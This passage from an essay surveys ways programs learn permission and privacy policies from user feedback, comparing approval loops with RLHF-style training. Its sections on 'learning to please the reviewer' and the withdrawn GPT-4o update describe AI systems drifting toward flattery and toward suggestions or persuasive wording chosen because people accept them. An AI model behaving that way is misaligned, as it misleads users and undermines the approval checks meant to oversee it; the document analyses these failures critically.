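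Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues allow the program to use these answers as extra feedback, but their scoring formula counts only audits of decisions. A program that followed only the formula would probably rank a rejected suggestion first again next time, because a rejection changes neither Eric's policy nor his log. The program therefore has to record the rejection and infer something about what Eric meant by it.

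Programming tools provide the best data on how people treat suggestions, because programmers respond to them all day. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, distinguish two reasons for rejecting suggested code. The suggestion may be poor, the programmer may not want one at that moment, or both may be true.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) tested how much a programmer's state of mind helps to predict whether they will accept a suggestion. In the study, 21 programmers looked back over 1,096 suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and labeled what they had been doing at the time, using a list of twelve states. A model predicted acceptance by programmers it had not been trained on with 61.9% accuracy without these labels and 83.6% with them. A learner that treats every rejection as evidence of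 a bad suggestion will therefore learn some things that are false. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) also found that personal coding habits and project preferences help to distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones.

People also often reject policy suggestions they don't understand. An app could offer "wrong change", "not now" and "I don't understand" buttons. After "wrong change", it should stop proposing the edit until new evidence arrives. After "not now", it can try again in the evening, and after "I don't understand", it can reword the change or divide it into parts. This takes Eric no extra effort if the three buttons replace a single "Reject" button.

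### Learning from an edit

Unlike a rejection, an edit gives the program an alternative that the person prefers. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) shows how to learn from such alternatives. In coactive learning, the system presents an option, the person returns a somewhat better one, and neither has to know the best one.

The method describes each option y in a situation x by a list of numbers, its features, written φ(x, y). (This φ has nothing to do with the weight φ in the earlier scoring formula.) It assumes that the option's value to the person is a weighted sum of the features, with fixed weights w* that the program doesn't know. The program keeps its own weights w, presents the option with the highest w · φ(x, y), and adjusts w after each edit:

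w ← w + φ(edited) − φ(suggested)

Suppose Eric's program is choosing a new end time for his co-workers' rule. The features are how many past complaints each option would correct and how many extra hours a day it would make him visible. After earlier edits, the weights are 3 for complaints and −2 for hours.

| New end time | Complaints corrected | Extra hours a day | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
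|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17:30 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 18:00 | 4 | 1 | 10 | **5** |
| 19:00 | 5 | 2 | **11** | 4 |

The program suggests 19:00, and Eric changes it to 18:00. The difference between the two lists of features is (4, 1) − (5, 2) = (−1, −1), so the weights become 2 and −3, and the program would now suggest 18:00. The new weights also apply to other rules. Before the edit, correcting one complaint justified up to an hour and a half of extra visibility a day. Now it justifies only 40 minutes.

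If Eric had rejected 19:00, the program could have treated the present rule as his preferred alternative. The difference would have been (0, 0) − (5, 2), and the weights would have become −2 and −4. With a negative weight on complaints, the program would act as if Eric disliked having them corrected, and it would stop suggesting longer hours. His edit avoids this mistake by showing that he wanted a smaller extension.

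The same update could tune the patent's scoring formula, which is also mostly a weighted sum. Whenever Eric simplified a suggestion in a way that left an error uncorrected, the update would raise the penalties on complexity and deviation relative to the penalty on errors.

In this arrangement, the weights affect only which suggestions Eric sees, and his readable rules determine who can see him. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), by contrast, the weights are a robot's policy, and the robot takes whichever action scores highest. A correction can change what the robot does next without anyone approving a rule.

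### How fast it learns, and from whom

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on how bad the suggestions can be on average. The limit depends on how much each edit helps. An edit is α-informative if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the suggested option and the best one:

U(edited) − U(suggested) ≥ α · [U(best) − U(suggested)] − ξ

U is the option's value to the person, and ξ is an allowance for edits that fall short. Suppose Eric's true weights are 2 and −5, which give values of 0 for 19:00, 3 for 18:00 and 3.5 for 17:30. He gained 3 of a possible 3.5 by moving the end time from 19:00 to 18:00, so α is about 0.86 even though he missed the best option.

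The regret of a suggestion is the gap between its value and the value of the best option. Over T suggestions, the average regret is at most

(1/αT) · Σξ<sub>t</sub> + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the greatest length that a list of features can have, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weights. The proof is short. The program always presents its highest-scoring option, so each update points away from the current weights or at right angles to them. The weights therefore grow slowly, to a length of at most 2R√T. But every real improvement that the person makes pushes them further in the direction of w*. Weights of limited length can't go far in any direction, so the improvements can't add up to more than 2R√T · ‖w*‖. Since each edit closes a fraction α of the gap, the total gap is limited too.

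The second term falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many suggestions. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no coactive algorithm can do better in general when values are weighted sums of features. If the program saves feedback and updates only after every k suggestions, the second term grows by a factor of √k, because the person keeps receiving unimproved suggestions between updates.

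The guarantee is nearly useless for Eric because he sees so few suggestions. In the example, R and ‖w*‖ are both √29, which makes the second term about 68/√T. No option is more than 3.5 worse than the best, so the guarantee is uninformative until he has seen about 374 suggestions, which would take two years at one every other day. But this is a worst-case figure, and actual learning can be much faster. If Eric next changed 18:00 to 17:30, the weights would become 1 and −3.5, and the program would suggest his best option after only two edits.

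The guarantee also relies on assumptions about users that are often untrue. *Coactive Critiquing* describes the theory's ideal user as someone who, apart from occasional mistakes, can always improve on an option that isn't the best.

Users sometimes make an option worse by changing it. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a software toolbox for tuning robots to people's preferences, give the example of someone walking in an exoskeleton who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. They recommend assuming more noise in suggested improvements than in choices between two options the person has tried. In their model, the probability that someone prefers an edited option is g((r(edited) − r(suggested))/c), where r is an option's true value, g is an S-shaped curve and c is the amount of noise. With the curve they favour, if the edited option is truly one unit better, someone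 would prefer it 88% of the time when c is 0.5, but 73% when c is 1. Eric also edits a rule before he has experienced the result, like the person who asks for a faster gait.

A busy user may also accept a mediocre suggestion without editing it. The program then learns nothing, and the lost value is counted in the allowance ξ. If this keeps happening, the first term of the bound never shrinks.

The choice of features and their units can also cause problems. Eric may have shortened the extension because he leaves for the gym at six. Neither of his two features concerns the gym, but the update would still change both weights. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) extends the method to elicit features as well as preferences, which could help when a person's reason is missing from the list. Units matter because they affect how far an edit moves the program's suggestions. If the program measured visibility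 in minutes and started with an equivalent weight, the same edit would change that weight by 60, and the program would stop suggesting any extension.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary behaviour meets the main requirement. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students searching the web, and built an "edited" ranking for each search by moving the results the student had clicked to the top. By assessors' relevance ratings, the edited ranking was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, and in most of the rest it was unchanged. This held even when the experimenters had reversed the original results. But searchers can see a title and summary before clicking, while Eric has less information about next month's requests.

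### Planning for advice that the user may refuse

A program that plans several suggestions ahead also has to consider what happens if the person accepts one and refuses the next. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that the best plan can be bad advice. If a user accepts suggestions with probability p and otherwise acts as he would have done alone, his behaviour is a mixture:

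π<sub>p</sub> = p · π<sub>suggested</sub> + (1 − p) · π<sub>user</sub>

The example has two turns. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the start, and would choose at random if he ever reached the second choice. The ideal plan is to go right twice. But if the assistant recommends that plan and the user follows each recommendation with probability p, he earns (1 − p)/2 + p² on average, which is more than 0.5 only if p is above one half. At p = 0.25 he earns about 0.44, less than the 0.5 he would earn without advice.

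The same thing can happen with rules. Suppose the program is designed to reach a rule that makes Eric visible until six from Monday to Thursday, and it plans to suggest extending all five days and then removing Friday evening. If Eric accepts the extension but refuses or ignores the removal, his co-workers can see him on Friday evenings, which he never wanted. If this harms him as much as the finished rule would help him, compared with his old rule, then starting the sequence helps on average only when he is more than 50% likely to accept the removal.

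It is safer to first put Friday in a rule of its own, which changes no decisions, and then extend the other four days. If Eric stops halfway, the policy is slightly longer but makes the same decisions as before. The program could also put both edits in one suggestion, but Eric would then have more to read.

Dieckow and Murena solve the general problem by building the chance of refusal into the task, then planning for a mixture of accepted and refused suggestions. In theory, if the assistant knows the user's habits and acceptance rate, the user is never worse off on average than when acting alone. Their assistant starts without knowing either and estimates both from what the user does after each suggestion. An approval loop makes part of this estimation easier because the user's click shows whether they accepted.

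The method was tested on simulated users in a grid. Planning for refusal helped most when users seldom accepted suggestions, and performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how likely they were to accept. When each suggestion made users less likely to accept the next and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most. These tests don't show that real users respond this way, but the advice to assume a low acceptance rate at first seems sensible.

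For a single suggestion, *When to Show a Suggestion?* gives a simple threshold. Showing it is a waste of time if the probability of acceptance is below

P* = (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to do the work after rejecting it − time to fix it up after accepting it)

If Eric needs 20 seconds to check a suggested rule, two minutes to write one himself and 20 seconds to adjust an accepted one, P* is 20/100, or 20%. This calculation includes only time, so a program might reasonably show a suggestion he is less likely to accept if it would close a serious gap in his privacy.

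### Learning to please the reviewer

The main objection to training on acceptances is that a program that estimates which suggestions people will accept can also choose suggestions because they are likely to be accepted. Acceptance is supposed to be a check on the program's suggestions, but a program trained to maximise it learns to suggest whatever people accept. People accept good changes, but they may also accept changes that look small or arrive when they are too busy to read them.

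*When to Show a Suggestion?* provides some evidence that ranking suggestions by predicted acceptance can favour less useful ones. The researchers trained a model to predict acceptance from the Copilot records of 535 programmers. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and had the model rank the fragments. The complete solution was correct, so a useful ranking would have put it at or near the top. When the prompt already contained at least one line of code, the top-ranked fragment for more than 60 problems ended within the first fifth of the solution. For at least 40 problems it was only the first token. A short fragment contains less that could be wrong, so it is more likely to be accepted, but it is much less useful to the programmer.

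The bias didn't appear when the prompt contained only a description of the task. The researchers point out that Copilot may have shown programmers many short suggestions in the first place, and the experiment didn't ask programmers to judge the fragments. Eric's app might still do something similar, extending his rule by five minutes at a time because he never refuses an extension that small.

AI agents could have the opposite bias. Most participants in the Conleash study used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. A system trained on such clicks could learn to propose broad permissions, and to do so when people are most impatient. A language model could also learn which wording makes a broad permission sound harmless. Given enough clicks, a system could learn this without any intention to deceive, though no experiment covered here has tested this for permission rules.

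Filtering makes such errors hard to notice. In a test on past data, the Copilot researchers could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions. Programmers had rejected 91.3% of these and accepted the rest. Once a filter is in use, nobody responds to the suggestions it hides, so the program can't learn which ones the person would have wanted.

One response is to train on signals other than acceptance. De Moor and colleagues trained a filter to predict when programmers want a suggestion, and counted every manual request as a success, even if the programmer then rejected the result. They also evaluated the filter with a score that weights the quality and timing of suggestions equally. This makes the filter depend less on acceptance, although automatic suggestions still count as successes only if the programmer accepts them.

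A policy learner can do better by returning to the audits. The program can rank suggestions by the decisions they would correct, as the patent's formula does, and use acceptances only to decide when to show them. After a change, it can check whether people complain less and whether they undo the change. Audits are also biased, because a wrong disclosure may go unnoticed, so the program should also ask about a few random decisions that the new rule allowed.

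Designers can also limit what the program can optimise. If ordinary code writes the description of each change from a fixed template, the learner can't experiment with persuasive wording. The program could occasionally show Eric a suggestion that the model predicts he will refuse, to test whether the prediction is right. Even a rejected suggestion can be valuable, as the Copilot researchers note. If Eric dismisses "add colleagues" and then adds his superiors by hand, the suggestion reminded him of a real problem, and the program should count it as at least a partial success.

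I worry least about a program that searches a short list of edits and scores them on audits, and most about a language model trained on millions of clicks. In both cases, the value of an approval depends on how well people judge the changes, which only user studies can measure.

### Edits by hand and audits that no longer apply

The person can also change the policy by hand without waiting for a suggestion. Cranshaw and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm should incorporate these changes because her preferences may change. A direct edit gives the program her current preferences, while the audits in the log may still reflect her earlier ones.

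Suppose Eric has marked 12 disclosures to Bob as right, then changes teams and removes Bob from the Co-Workers group. With the weights from the earlier example, his new policy has 12 errors, because it would refuse 12 requests he once wanted to grant. Putting Bob back would remove all 12 errors and add a penalty of 0.5 for the edit. The program's next suggestion will therefore probably be "Add Bob to Co-Workers". Eric can reject it, but if the program ignores rejections, the suggestion will keep returning until he has confirmed about 12 refusals to Bob. He is unlikely to do that, because people seldom audit decisions they agree with.

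Both learners from Carnegie Mellon have this weakness, because they use all past audits at every revision. The Gaussian learner would keep moving the policy towards what the old audits support, even if the person had just moved it the other way.

The program could give old audits less weight. If their weight halved every 30 days, Eric's 12 audits would count as three after two months. But this would also weaken old audits that are still correct, such as his refusals to Steve, and the suggestion would keep annoying him in the meantime.

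A more precise remedy is to set aside only the audits that the edit contradicts. The program can find them by running the old and new policies on every audited request. It shouldn't set them aside without asking, because the contradiction might be a mistake. If Eric removed a whole group to hide from one person, the old audits would be the only sign that he had also shut out several friends. The app could ask him at once: "This change reverses 12 decisions that you marked as right. Have you changed your mind about them?" If he says yes, the program stops using those audits. If the change is only for a holiday, it can restore them when he returns.

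### When several people own the policy

A firewall often has more than one administrator, and they may disagree about decisions and suggestions. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues let the program combine feedback from several users. The program can also consider each user's identity and role when it infers feedback they did not give explicitly. The users can then vote to choose among the suggestions. The designer decides how the program combines the feedback and counts the votes.

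If the program adds up everyone's audits, the person who audits most has the most influence. An administrator with 40 audits would outweigh two colleagues with five each, even if both disagreed with her. The program can average each person's audits before combining them, or give more weight to the person responsible for security. Learning from several people's edits is no easier, because the edits can cancel out. If Tom's edits move the weights by (−1, −1) and Lena's by (1, 1), the weights end up where they started, which suits neither of them.

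Voting on one small change at a time can also send the policy round in a circle. Suppose three administrators have three options for port 80:

- Mara would keep it closed. If it has to be open, she prefers all day to office hours, because a schedule is harder to monitor.
- Tom would open it all day, and prefers office hours to keeping it closed.
- Lena would open it in office hours, and prefers keeping it closed to opening it all day.

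The port starts closed. Tom and Lena vote to open it during office hours. Tom and Mara then vote to keep it open all day. Finally, Mara and Lena vote to close it again. A majority has approved every change, and the policy is back where it began. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle. Putting all three options on one ballot, with a rule for breaking ties, wouldn't remove the disagreement, but the administrators could reach a decision and keep it until something changed.

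For security rules, a designer might require everyone's approval to grant more access but let any one owner restrict it. This suits a firewall where wrongly allowing a connection does far more harm than wrongly blocking one. It also makes access much easier to remove than to restore, so one cautious administrator could gradually close ports that her colleagues need. The group would need a way to appeal, such as asking a manager to settle the dispute.

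## Feedback used only as training data

Someone who clicks thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer doesn't know what the click will change, because the developer uses it to retrain a model and never shows her the changes, whereas an administrator who votes against opening port 80 knows which rule the vote concerns.

### From compared answers to a new model

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually start with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. This person is often a paid labeller who may never use the finished product.

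The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

If two answers have the same score, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. The predicted chance is 73% for an answer that scores one point higher than the other, and 88% for one that scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

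Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π<sub>start</sub>)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the new model and π<sub>start</sub> is the model before this training. KL is the divergence used earlier for Gaussian components, in one direction only. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared, so without the penalty the language model can drift towards strange answers that score well but that nobody would like.

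For a single prompt, the best trade-off has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>. Suppose the starting model gives a frank answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. The probability of the flattering answer then rises to 29% with β = 2, 40% with β = 1, and 93% with β = 0.25.

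The penalty limits change much as the deviation term does in scoring suggested rules. But a small deviation also makes a rule change easier for the rule's owner to check, whereas in RLHF no user sees the change. The penalty averages over prompts, so it can permit a large change on a narrow topic. In the example, raising flattery from 20% to 93% on 1% of prompts incurs a smaller penalty than raising it from 20% to 28% on all of them. If that 1% consisted of questions about people's own business plans, the users who asked them would get far more flattery, even though the model had barely changed on average.

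### Repeated rounds and feedback from live use

"One-off" describes a single round of training, and developers often run many. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that once an agent is in use, its developers can let it keep learning, keep its policy fixed, or retrain it when its environment changes. The customer and end user decide where and how to use it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training.

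According to the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS, the company behind the coding tool Cursor said in March 2026 that it can release a new version of its model every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and turns them into rewards, based for example on whether a programmer kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied message afterwards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it.

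Cursor gives a good reason for learning from live use rather than from simulated users: any mistake in the simulation would become a mistake in the training. Learning from real users avoids this problem, though their reactions can still be misleading. For example, a programmer may keep a poor edit because she hasn't noticed the bug in it.

A five-hour cycle could produce 33 versions a week. Even if the company could describe each one in a sentence, few programmers would read the descriptions. A single programmer also couldn't stop a version that everyone shares by refusing it.

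### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

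An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 40% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.60. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. A developer who raised the weight from 40% to 50% would reward flattery without intending to, even though neither signal's scores had changed.

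OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when combined. The case is therefore good evidence that combining plausible improvements can go wrong, but weaker evidence of how much the clicks contributed.

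Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release finished, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

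OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records how someone felt about an answer when they read it. If the answer encouraged them to leave their job, they may not find out for months whether the advice was good. A click also applies to only one answer, so someone who likes a kind reply on a bad day hasn't asked for the model to be kinder all year.

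User approval might not have prevented this. The people in the trial liked the new model, and many users would probably have accepted a change described as "more supportive". But a user who had accepted it would have known a week later which change had caused the flattery, and could have reversed it herself. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively, so users who noticed the flattery had to work out for themselves that the model had changed. They could write custom instructions asking for franker answers, but they couldn't keep the old version.

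OpenAI responded by strengthening its own review. It said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good, add an optional early testing phase, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities, since one default can't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

### Predicting what one person would allow

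A permission predictor uses feedback in the same way on a smaller scale, learning from a person's past answers and then answering for her.

*Privacy Wizards for Social Networking Sites* (Fang and LeFevre, 2010) describes a wizard built for Facebook that asks the user a series of simple questions, such as whether she wants to share her date of birth with Alice Adams. It then predicts her answer for every friend she hasn't labelled. To do this, it mainly uses the clusters it finds among her friends, such as colleagues or old classmates who know one another, because people tend to treat everyone in a cluster alike.

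The wizard chooses its questions by uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning. After each round, it estimates the probability that the user would allow each remaining friend, and it asks about the friends whose probability is closest to 50%. If it is already 95% sure about the user's colleagues, it doesn't ask about another colleague.

Fang and LeFevre tested the method on the preferences of 45 Facebook users, who had an average of 219 friends. After 25 answers, the wizard's settings were right for over 90% of friends on average. At 90% accuracy, someone with 219 friends would still have about 22 wrong settings. Most participants were the researchers' colleagues, so other people's preferences might be harder to predict.

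The wizard was less accurate for friends added later. Averaged over different amounts of labelling, its accuracy on them was 82%, compared with 74% for giving each new friend the user's most common answer. Privacy settings last for years and people keep adding friends, so this figure is probably a better guide to long-term accuracy.

Fang and LeFevre describe the basic wizard as essentially a black box, and offer advanced users a view of the model as a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that ends in "allow" or "deny". The user can see where the program has little evidence and label more friends there. She can't rewrite a branch, so she can only give more examples and hope that the next tree is better.

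In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues predicted whether people would allow Android apps to access sensitive data. They recorded how 131 people used their phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the person would have allowed an app's recent access to something sensitive, such as location or text messages. People wanted to refuse 60% of the requests they were asked about, but their 4,224 answers had no effect on the phone, which granted every request.

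Newer versions of Android asked the user for permission the first time an app requested a type of data, then applied the answer to every later request. In a simulation, this method matched people's later answers about 84% of the time. The researchers' model also used whether the app was visible on the screen, the time of day, and how often the person had refused similar requests. They trained it on data from the other 130 participants and up to 12 of the person's own answers. After 12 answers, its median accuracy was 96.8%.

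Users differed widely around that median. About half of the participants (53%) allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, which makes them easy to predict. For the others, whose answers depended on the circumstances, asking once was right only 64% of the time. The model made 43% fewer errors for this group, which still works out to an accuracy of only about 80%.

The study also suggests a limit to simple rules. Whether an app was visible clearly influenced people's answers, but accuracy didn't improve when the simulation asked once for each combination of app, permission and visibility. The learned model could weigh visibility against other clues. Asking about every access wasn't feasible, because the phones received a sensitive request roughly every six seconds.

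*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested a similar idea for agents that use people's personal data. The researchers asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no just for that time, with the assistant asking again later. A language model then predicted their answers from their past decisions, what they had said about themselves, and the decisions of similar people.

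The predictor was right 85.1% of the time, but a program that answered "always share" to every request would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of the person's past decisions, the predictor scored only 66.9%. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy reached 94.4%, but it answered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest for the user.

The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants gave these answers for about 45% of the data requests and wanted the assistant to ask again for the other 55%. The 85.1% therefore applies only to decisions that people were willing to settle in advance, which are probably easier than the others. An assistant in real use would also need to recognise which requests the user wants to decide each time.

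Accuracy was also lower for some of the most sensitive data. It was 59.1% for payment details, mainly because the predictor would have withheld them in 87.5% of the cases where people would have agreed to share them. These errors are inconvenient but fairly safe. However, across all types of data, the predictor would also have shared 15.2% of what people wanted to keep private.

People's answers were not always a good guide to what the agent should share, either. When participants wrongly believed that the agent needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on such answers could reproduce them perfectly and still lead the agent to share too much. A person reviewing a written rule could make the same mistake, but she or someone she trusts could later find it by reading the rule.

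### Choosing between readable policies during training

*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PASTEL, a method in which people compare whole policies that they can read. It falls between the predictors above and a shared policy. PASTEL trains decision trees to control an agent, for example one that balances a pole on a cart. Several trees may balance the pole equally well, but one may be shorter or use information that people find more sensible.

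PASTEL describes each tree by four features, including its performance, its depth and its number of leaves (the points where it makes a decision). Like coactive learning, it assumes that the user's preference is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights θ. After the user picks one of two trees, the program adjusts its estimate of θ using the same kind of formula as an RLHF reward model.

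Next, the program creates new trees by swapping branches between trees that score well under the current estimate and making random changes to the results. It keeps the promising ones, shows the user two more trees, and repeats the process. It also removes any tree that is worse than another on some feature and better on none, because the user's choice between those two would reveal little about her priorities.

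Milani and colleagues compared PASTEL with a version that collected all the feedback before breeding new trees. On the pole-balancing task, both scored about 0.99 out of 1 for how closely the final tree matched the preferences. On a simple driving task, PASTEL scored 0.98 and the version with separate stages scored 0.72. The first trees for the driving task were poor, and the version with separate stages used all its questions on them.

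This is one of the few experiments that isolate the benefit of collecting feedback while the policy is still changing. The program chose the final tree in both versions, so the benefit did not come from users approving changes.

The preferences, however, came from simulated users whose choices followed the same formula that PASTEL assumes and whose weights never changed. Milani and colleagues also report that PASTEL performed well with noisy choices, but this is hard to interpret because the settings they describe as harder have larger values of β, which make a user's choices more consistent in their formula.

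PASTEL needed only 20 questions for one task and 40 for the other. But comparing two decision trees takes much longer than answering a question about Alice Adams, and the researchers didn't measure how long it would take real people. The user can read the final tree and the estimated weights, but she can't change one branch directly or reject the tree and keep an old one unless the designer adds those steps.

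### When one mistake leads to another

PASTEL gets its first trees from VIPER, a method in which a well-trained neural network corrects a decision tree as the tree learns. VIPER builds on DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011 to address a problem that arises when a program learns from someone else's behaviour.

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how to return from the edge. If the program drifts towards the edge, it hasn't learned what to do there and will probably make another mistake.

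In the worst case, one mistake causes the program to get every later step of the trip wrong. If the chance of a first mistake is 1% at each step, the program will get about 37 of 100 steps wrong on average, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later steps. For small error rates ε, the average number of wrong steps in this worst case grows roughly with εT², where T is the number of steps, so a trip twice as long can have four times as many wrong steps.

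DAgger lets the program act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the program reaches. It adds the expert's answers to all the earlier examples, retrains the program, and repeats. If the program can learn to follow the expert well in these situations, and a single mistake is not too hard to recover from, the total penalty grows only in proportion to T.

This matters little for a location app's decisions, because one mistake doesn't usually lead to a series of others. If the app wrongly refuses Bob on Monday, Ann will probably still ask on Tuesday, and the app will be no worse at answering her. A 1% error rate over 100 requests means about one mistake, whichever policy was in force when Eric supplied the labels. The labels still have to cover the kinds of request that arrive.

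A predictor's mistake could change what an AI agent requests next. If the predictor wrongly denies the agent access to a calendar, the agent may search the user's email for the same dates. The predictor then has to classify a request that a correct answer would have prevented, and the user may never have labelled one like it. The Android study couldn't have detected such effects, because the phones granted every request while the researchers collected their data.

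A version of this problem also affects RLHF. The language model is trained on its own answers, but the reward model that scores them was trained on people's comparisons of answers from an earlier version. As the language model changes, its answers become less and less like the ones the reward model was trained on. Collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers helps for the same reason that DAgger does. An approval loop gets this benefit without a special procedure, because people audit the current policy's decisions.

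### The two approaches point by point

| | One-off training on feedback | Shared policy with approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Who authorises a change** | The developer, for the whole model | The person or group that owns the policy, for each edit |
| **Size of a change** | Any size; a penalty can limit the average | Usually one or a few edits, which can add up |
| **Reversal** | The developer restores an older version for everyone | The person undoes one edit |
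| **Adaptation** | At the next round of training | When the person accepts or makes an edit |
| **Expressive power** | Anything the model can learn | What the rule language can state |
| **User effort** | Little or none | Auditing and reviewing for as long as the policy is in use |
| **Testing before release** | Large test sets, expert testers and user trials | A replay of the person's own log |

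A person can undo one rule and keep the rest of her policy, but reversing a training update can also remove unrelated changes. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it removed the whole update, including any improvements unrelated to flattery.

One-off training has three considerable advantages. The first is **pooled data**. A new user of an approval loop may start with a poor policy and have only her own audits to improve it, perhaps five after a day. The Android model could predict a new user's decisions with a median accuracy of about 67% from other people's answers, and 75% when it used her ordinary phone habits instead, such as how she locked her screen. It was much more accurate with a few of her own answers, but it could make these predictions before she did any work.

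Pooling also makes testing more precise. If Eric's policy gets 90% of 70 randomly chosen decisions right, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. With 10,000 decisions, it is about half a point, so a developer can detect a small loss of accuracy that Eric would miss. But even a large test set measures only the faults someone thought to test for, as the GPT-4o update showed, and an average can hide a change that badly harms a few users.

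**Expressive power** matters most for tasks that no set of rules can describe. Nobody can write a list of conditions that produces good summaries, but people can tell which of two summaries is better, and RLHF needs only that judgement. Permissions are easier to describe with rules because the decision is usually yes or no, and the relevant facts, such as who is asking and for what, are often simple to name. Even so, a readable rule language leaves out some of what people want.

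Training on feedback also reduces **the burden on the user**. A person who never opens a settings page gets only her starting policy from an approval loop, but she benefits from a better model without doing anything. This is a strong argument when the stakes are low and people mostly want the same thing, as with a spam filter, but it is weaker when people disagree. The GPT-4o update gave everyone the same personality, and participants in the agent study disagreed most about data such as account credentials and employment details, where a wrong disclosure could do real harm.

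Learned privacy personas combine the two approaches, because a program learns them from many people's preferences and each user decides whether to adopt one. A model trained on pooled data could also handle decisions that come too quickly to ask the user about, within limits the user has approved.

### When preferences change

Suppose Eric has labelled 40 disclosures to his colleague Ann, all of them "allow". Ann then leaves for a competitor, and he no longer wants her to know where he is. She asks for his location five times a day.

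If the app uses a model that a developer trained once and froze, it will keep showing Ann his location for as long as he uses that version.

Now suppose the app keeps learning and decides by a majority vote of all Eric's labels for Ann. He marks every disclosure as wrong. After eight days he has given 40 "deny" labels and the vote is tied. The 41st label, on the ninth day, changes the decision, and by then Ann has seen his location 41 times. If he labels only one request a day, the change takes 41 days and she sees his location about 200 times.

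If Eric can edit the policy, he removes Ann from the list on the day she leaves. The edit applies to her next request, so she never sees his location again.

Majority voting over a whole history is an unusually slow way to learn. If the program counted only the last 20 labels, 11 "deny" labels would be enough to change the decision, which would happen on the third day. But a few unusual days could then reverse a decision that had been right for months. The Android researchers tested a model that updated after each answer and could follow changing preferences. It reached 93.8% accuracy and combined data from many people with features that recorded each person's past refusals. Without those personal features, Eric's 41 labels would make almost no difference to a model trained on thousands of people.

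*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* acknowledges the problem and gives a similar case, in which a user stops trusting someone. It concludes that a complete system would need both the predictor and ways for people to make explicit decisions and revoke earlier permissions.

A direct edit works best when the person knows that her preference has changed and can state the new one, as after Ann's departure. Other changes happen gradually. Over a year, Eric might become less willing to be visible at weekends, refusing one more request each month, without ever thinking of it as a new rule. A program that keeps collecting his labels could detect the change before he does. It could then start refusing those requests itself, or show him the pattern and ask whether he wants to hide his location at weekends.

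## What user studies show about control

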